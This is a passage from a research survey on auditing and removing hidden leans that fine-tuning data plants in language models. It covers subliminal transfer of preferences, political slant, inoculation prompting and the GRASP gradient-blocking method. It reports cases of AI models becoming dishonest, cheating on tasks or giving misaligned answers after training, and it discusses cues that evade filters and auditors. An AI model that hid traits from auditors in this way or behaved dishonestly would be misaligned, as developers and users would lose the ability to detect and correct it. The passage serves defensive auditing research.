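In reinforcement learning, even a log of the model's outputs and their scores may not be enough for an audit. Tang and colleagues tested a related method in which a student model continues ordinary documents and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. Filters kept the target animal out of the text, yet a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the effect in one test, which means that much of the cue was in probabilities that never appear in the text.

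Storing those probabilities would take about 100 gigabytes per million tokens of text, since Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each probability would take two bytes. It is easier to keep the teacher's weights and the student's text and recalculate the probabilities when an auditor asks for them.

Deletion is also harder to interpret in reinforcement learning. If a developer removes one high-scoring output from a fixed dataset, the other examples stay the same. During reinforcement learning, the model would have been slightly different without that output and would have written different outputs afterward. The usual influence formula assumes fixed data, so it doesn't account for those later changes. Liu and colleagues' library can record gradients during reinforcement learning without changes to the training code, but it doesn't remove this problem, and Dagli and colleagues leave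 reinforcement learning to future work. Changing the reward and repeating the run would be a more direct test.

Ceron and colleagues left out OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data because it is mostly mathematics and code. That was sensible for a study of political content. Subject matter is a poor reason to skip a dataset when auditing for an unstated preference, because Kim and Choi's judges passed on traces of a preference by scoring invented words.

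### Closed training sets

Outsiders can't use most of the methods that search or change training data on the leading companies' models, because the companies don't publish that data. Murray and colleagues could trace misplaced behaviour to its causes only in Tülu 3, not in the closed models they tested. Of the three models in Ceron and colleagues' audit, only OLMo 3 had published data for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Researchers who bring their own data may still not know how a model is trained on it. Nief and colleagues studied subliminal learning in open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a model.

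An outsider can still test a closed model's answers and, if the company offers fine-tuning, compare the model with a fine-tuned copy. The company can do much more, as OpenAI did with the goblins, but then the public has to trust its account.

### Whether planted preferences resemble real ones

Nearly all of the methods' successes involve preferences that researchers planted, because an audit can only be marked right or wrong if someone knows the answer. Before Ye and colleagues automated the search, the five earlier papers they list had produced 90 datasets with surprising side effects, many of them about favourite animals or attitudes to particular people and places. Ye and colleagues' judges rated many of the new datasets as natural as real fine-tuning data. Similar effects also happen by accident, as in Tülu 3, where the invention questions behind some of the model's false denials made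 up less than 0.03 percent of its fine-tuning data.

That example is less reassuring about a general lean. Few other examples in the mix are about who invented something, so little else teaches the model how to answer. A political lean from a few thousand tax answers would have to compete with everything else in the mix that affects the model's outlook. Mixing in generic data weakened the ideological shifts that Graham and colleagues reported.

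Dilution also makes cues harder for an auditor to detect. Suppose a cue averages half a standard deviation per example in a planted dataset. A test for that named cue has an even chance of detecting it with 15 examples. If the dataset makes up 1 percent of a larger mix and the rest carries no such cue, the average falls to 0.005 standard deviations, and the test needs about 154,000 examples. An auditor who knows each example's source can avoid this problem by testing the sources separately. Recording the source of each example would probably help more than any improvement in the statistics.

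Planted traits are also unrealistic because they have nothing to do with the task. When Egan and colleagues compare datasets from one teacher, their proof assumes that the trait doesn't help the model perform the tasks. They think this assumption is unlikely to cause problems, because the skills that developers want to transfer don't require particular preferences or personas. The training that contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty may be a counterexample, since removing that training also weakened the next model's business skills. If a little dishonesty had helped the model make money, the trait and the skill would have varied together, and the method could have failed to distinguish them.

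Planted tests are therefore good evidence that a method can work, but they give little indication of how often it would succeed on a production mix. A more convincing trial would hide several preferences at known strengths in a mix of a million examples, include other mixes with nothing hidden, and not tell the auditors which mixes were which.

The table compares the methods by the largest dataset used in studies of each one. The methods that can recover an unnamed preference also need something else, such as a faulty answer or data that comes from a single teacher. The clearest evidence of cause comes from training more models.

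| Method | Study | Largest dataset | Must the auditor name the preference? | Does it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the trained model | Graham and colleagues | Any size, since it needs only answers | Yes | Only with control models |
| Classifying documents | Ceron and colleagues | 473,837 documents | Yes | No |
| Sparse autoencoder on preference data | Wedgwood and colleagues | At least 27,734 pairs | No | No |
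| TURF | Murray and colleagues | About 940,000 examples | No, but it needs a faulty answer | No |
| Base-model probabilities | Amram | 1,000 lists per teacher | Yes | No |
| Editing the prompt | Murray and colleagues | 1,500 questions | Yes | For the cue in the prompt, not for the data |
| Influence scores | Chang and colleagues | 365 million passages | No, but it needs an answer that shows it | Estimates it, often poorly |
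| Removing data and retraining | Sindlinger and colleagues | 5.6 billion tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast by a strong model | Chen and colleagues | 1,000 examples | Yes | No |
| Examples in a prompt | Graham and colleagues | 200 examples | Only to choose the questions | No |
| Recovering a hidden prompt (SALVE) | *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* | 25,000 pairs | No | No |
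| Comparing one teacher's datasets | Egan and colleagues | Ten tasks | No | Partly |
| Trial on a small model | Ye and colleagues | About 150 examples per dataset | Only to choose the questions | For the small model |

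## Removing the cue while keeping the task

An auditor who finds a cue has to remove it without making the data less useful for teaching the task. This is easy when the cue is a closing sentence, but the words that teach the task can also carry the slant. Lenders have the same difficulty with postcodes, which can help predict repayment but can also be a proxy for race.

### Feature repair

Feldman and colleagues alter the features of a dataset until they no longer predict the protected attribute. Suppose women's scores on a test average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The score then reveals a good deal about an applicant's sex. The repair finds each applicant's rank within their own group and sets

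repaired score = median, across the groups, of the scores at that rank.

A woman who scores 750 and a man who scores 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. After the repair, the two groups have identical distributions and everyone keeps their rank within their group. The outcomes the model learns to predict don't change. A developer can also move each score only part of the way, which removes less of the cue but usually preserves more accuracy.

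The loss in usefulness from removing the cue varies widely. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error in predicting the outcome. Full repair for gender lowered it from about 74 to 72 percent in the Adult income data. Full repair for age lowered it from about 72 to 50 percent in the German credit data, which is no better than chance.

The method also repairs one feature at a time, so it can miss a complex proxy. In Tschantz's coin-flip example, each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair would change nothing and the two features together would still reveal the attribute.

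Sharma proposes adjusting only the features that fail the proxy test. The length of an applicant's credit history, for instance, is useful to a lender but can reveal age. Capping it might hide the age and keep some of its predictive value. More generally, a small model computes a correction from the applicant's other features. It is trained to make the adjusted feature less revealing while keeping the correction small. In Sharma's tests, adjusted features had less proxy capacity, and predictions were still better with them than with the features left out.

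Neither method carries over directly to text. Both need examples with known or estimated group labels, and nobody can rank paragraphs by tone and replace each one with the median.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

US disparate impact law has a test for deciding how much accuracy to give up. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes this test in employment cases. Even after the employer shows a business need, the plaintiff can win by proving that the employer could, without undue hardship, have found another practice that serves the same goal with less disparate impact.

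*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an algorithm almost always has a less discriminatory alternative, because many models predict equally well and some of them treat groups more equally. It places the duty to search on developers, who try many models anyway. Sharma reports a counterargument that a lender may reject any less accurate alternative because it would no longer serve the business objective. Under that argument, a lender could reject full repair of the German credit data because it loses accuracy.

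*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Federal agencies have since retreated. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on October 29 to challenge the CFPB's new lending rule.

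Whatever the courts decide, the test is a sensible one for training data. It asks whether other data, or another way of training on the same data, could teach the same task with less of the lean. The conversational version of the economics answers was such an alternative, since it shifted GPT-4.1's politics less.

### Deleting, balancing and diluting

Deletion works best when the cue is a word. OpenAI could filter goblins out of its training data, though it also had to remove the reward that favoured them. A slant is much harder for a filter to detect. When Graham and colleagues collected questions and answers from think tanks, OpenAI's moderation classifier removed only 4 of 263. After training on the right-leaning part of the remainder, GPT-4.1 gave highly extreme answers to 24.7 percent of the prompts designed to elicit them, up from 0.4 percent. The left-leaning part raised the figure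 to 5.1 percent. The classifier worked as intended, since it is designed to detect harmful content rather than politics, but a developer who relied on it would have had no warning that the data could make the model's answers more extreme.

A judge that looks for political slant would do better, though probably not well enough. The six models that rated the music answers often scored them as neutral, so a filter based on their ratings would keep many of the weak cues that add up. A stricter filter would remove too much, because every answer in the right-leaning economics data carries the stance and deleting them all would leave nothing to train on.

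Adding examples that point the other way keeps the original data, and it reduced Tülu 3's false denials about inventions. Opposing opinions may not cancel out as well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated English prompts in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. By analogy, training on a mixture of left-leaning and right-leaning answers might produce a model that sometimes takes one side and sometimes the other, rather than staying neutral.

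Graham and colleagues tested dilution by mixing each set of 200 economics answers with 200 answers to everyday and programming questions. They otherwise trained GPT-4.1 as before.

| Training data | Mean shift alone | Mean shift with generic data | Categories still significantly shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | +0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −0.02 | 2 of 10 |

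The right-leaning shift remained only on the environment (−0.10) and on science and technology (−0.04). The right-trained model's extreme answers also returned most of the way to their original level, while the left-trained model's barely changed. Graham and colleagues think dilution weakens a trained lean more when that lean opposes the model's existing one, and GPT-4.1 started out left of centre. If so, dilution is least effective against leans that exaggerate what the model already does, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to notice.

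Besides diluting the other training data, the generic answers probably kept the model close to its original behaviour, because GPT-4.1 had written them itself before any fine-tuning. Generic data from another source might work less well.

### Naming the trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt but keeps the training examples the same. The developer adds a system prompt with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, fine-tunes the model with that prompt in place, and then uses the model without it. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. When the prompt was an instruction to write in capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

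The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait unsurprising, so training has less to change. The gradient for a token of probability p contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as the token becomes more likely. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1 percent without the prompt and 99 percent with it, the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

The argument is exact for data from a prompted teacher. Suppose the developer trains a student with the same weights as the teacher and puts the teacher's own system prompt s in front of every example. The responses are then samples from the student's own distribution, and the average gradient at the start of training is

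Σ Pr[r | p, s] ∇log Pr[r | p, s] = ∇ Σ Pr[r | p, s] = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible responses r. On average, the data has nothing to teach. (Filtering the responses makes this only approximately true.)

Tan and colleagues tried this on about 30,000 number lists generated by a GPT-4.1 that loved owls. Ordinary training on the lists raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10 to 25 percent, and inoculation with a prompt about loving owls prevented the increase. A prompt about hating owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds did not. The equation doesn't explain this difference, which does fit Kim and Choi's finding that naming an animal matters more than expressing affection for it.

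The most useful result is that the single sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on their tasks, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. A developer therefore needs a fair idea of the trait but not an exact description. Small changes in wording also mattered, and "You are evil" worked much less well than prompts containing "malicious".

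Inoculation hides a trait more than it removes it. Tan and colleagues regard training on insecure code requested for educational purposes as a natural case of inoculation. Models trained this way sometimes gave misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class, while the original model did not. As with the wolf-loving students, an auditor should therefore test an inoculated model under many system prompts. Inoculation can also affect how well a model learns the task. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals.

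Tan and colleagues did not try inoculation on a political lean or in reinforcement learning, although they cite other work that found a similar method effective there. A developer could try a prompt describing a right-leaning economist for the tax answers, or the prompt that SALVE recovers for data from an unknown teacher.

### Blocking a factor nobody has named

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to do without the name. Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice:

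1. Fine-tune the model on the data in the usual way, with LoRA.
2. For each weight matrix that LoRA changed, find the single strongest pattern in the change. This is the matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are the change's top singular vectors, both of length 1.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along the pattern:

new gradient = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ.

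A cue such as a shared persona or slant should push the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task spreads its effect over many patterns of change. The method relies on this difference, and it also requires that the model give the cue a low probability, so that the cue's push is large. The strongest pattern is then mostly the cue, and blocking it removes only a little of what the model learns about the task.

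Blocking the pattern during training disrupts the model less than erasing it at test time, because the pattern may also have good uses. In a model trained on bad medical advice, erasing the pattern from the activations led to refusals on 65 of 800 general questions, compared with 10 under GRASP, which blocks it during training. Both methods nearly eliminated misaligned answers to those questions.

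In a 32-billion-weight model trained on insecure code, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 4 percent to zero. The model still wrote vulnerable code on 92.3 percent of the test prompts, against 93.9 percent after ordinary training. The political result is weaker. When the model was trained on the right-leaning Reddit posts about finance, GRASP cut the rightward shift on other subjects from 0.137 to 0.061. The financial advice improved from 0.77 to 0.99 on the five-point scale but was still worse than before fine-tuning, so this experiment isn't evidence that the method preserves a useful skill.

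The method could fail on a narrow dataset. If every answer names a sports team, the strongest pattern may be naming teams. If the stance is part of the task, as in the economics data, the method may block some of what the developer wanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern before removing it, which requires some of the judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

### When the cue has no readable meaning

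A filter can remove a cue only if its criterion is related to the cue. Keyword lists and language-model judges sort text by its meaning, so they miss cues that aren't part of that meaning, such as traces of a preference for owls in a list of numbers.

Under the log-linear account, such a filter achieves little. Suppose 10,000 lists have an average score of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, and a cautious filter discards half of them for reasons unrelated to owls. The remaining 5,000 still average 0.05, so they give a push of 250 against noise of about 71, which is a very clear signal.

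Changing the teacher is more promising. Graham and colleagues had Claude write their economics answers partly because it belongs to a different family from GPT-4.1, which should prevent most subliminal transfer. A developer who has only one teacher can use the method of Egan and colleagues, which compares several of the teacher's datasets. It works better than GRASP for faint traits because it looks for a consistent change in the weights rather than a large one. The developer exaggerates that change in the model to identify the trait, then subtracts the same direction from the original weight change in increasing amounts until the trait no longer shows up in a test. Egan and colleagues report that this suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss in task performance.

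### Which leans to remove

A developer may not want to remove every attitude a model picks up in training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own HR advice may want the model to adopt the attitude along with the advice. Some unintended effects are also welcome. For example, GPT-4.1 resisted dangerous health plans more firmly after training on plain scientific answers about food safety. Removing every attitude is also impossible if even balanced textbook answers shift a model's political leanings.

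One position is that a model should be neutral, whatever its developer prefers. This has obvious appeal for a chatbot that serves people of every political persuasion, but it requires a zero point. Graham and colleagues' results on four tests give different ones:

| Test of GPT-4.1 | Original | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average (0.5 is the midpoint) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
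| Closer to Democrats (+) or Republicans (−) | +0.047 | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis (0 is the centre) | −8.4 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −10.0 |
| Closest German party | Greens | Greens | Greens | Die Linke |

The second row comes from 1,506 questions in US opinion surveys, and the last from a German voting-advice questionnaire. Training on balanced answers produces the most neutral model as measured by the judge and the Political Compass. On the US surveys, training on right-leaning answers does, because it cancels the lean that GPT-4.1 already had. A developer who wants a neutral model might therefore choose the right-leaning data over the balanced data. However, the balanced data brought the model's answers closer to those of both parties, which may be a better goal than an equal distance from each.

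Another position is that a lean is acceptable if the developer discloses it. Readers of the Heritage Foundation know what to expect, and a model could come with a similar label. This respects the choice of a curator who wants the lean, but the curator may not know everything the training changed. A company that openly describes its views on HR is unlikely to add that its chatbot has also moved left on criminal justice. Nor would anyone think to disclose that training on right-leaning business finance made a model less willing to challenge a user's delusions. An honest label would have to describe the trained model's behaviour as well as its data, so the developer would still need the audit.

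The third position is to remove only what the task does not need. It follows the reasoning of the less discriminatory alternative and resembles Kilbertus's use of resolving variables, where an influence is allowed if it passes through an acceptable route. The HR model may keep its views on HR, but its views on policing should be removed if another way of training gives equally good HR advice without them. This seems the best default because a developer can test it without defining the political centre, by training with and without a remedy and comparing task performance and political lean. The developer can then disclose any lean that remains.

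The weakness of a rule that protects whatever the task needs is that the developer defines the task, just as a lender defines the business objective. A company could describe almost any leaning as part of its product. Some traits also help with the task but are still unacceptable. Such a rule might have kept the dishonesty that came with Claude Opus 4.7's business training, so a developer also has to decide which traits no task can justify.
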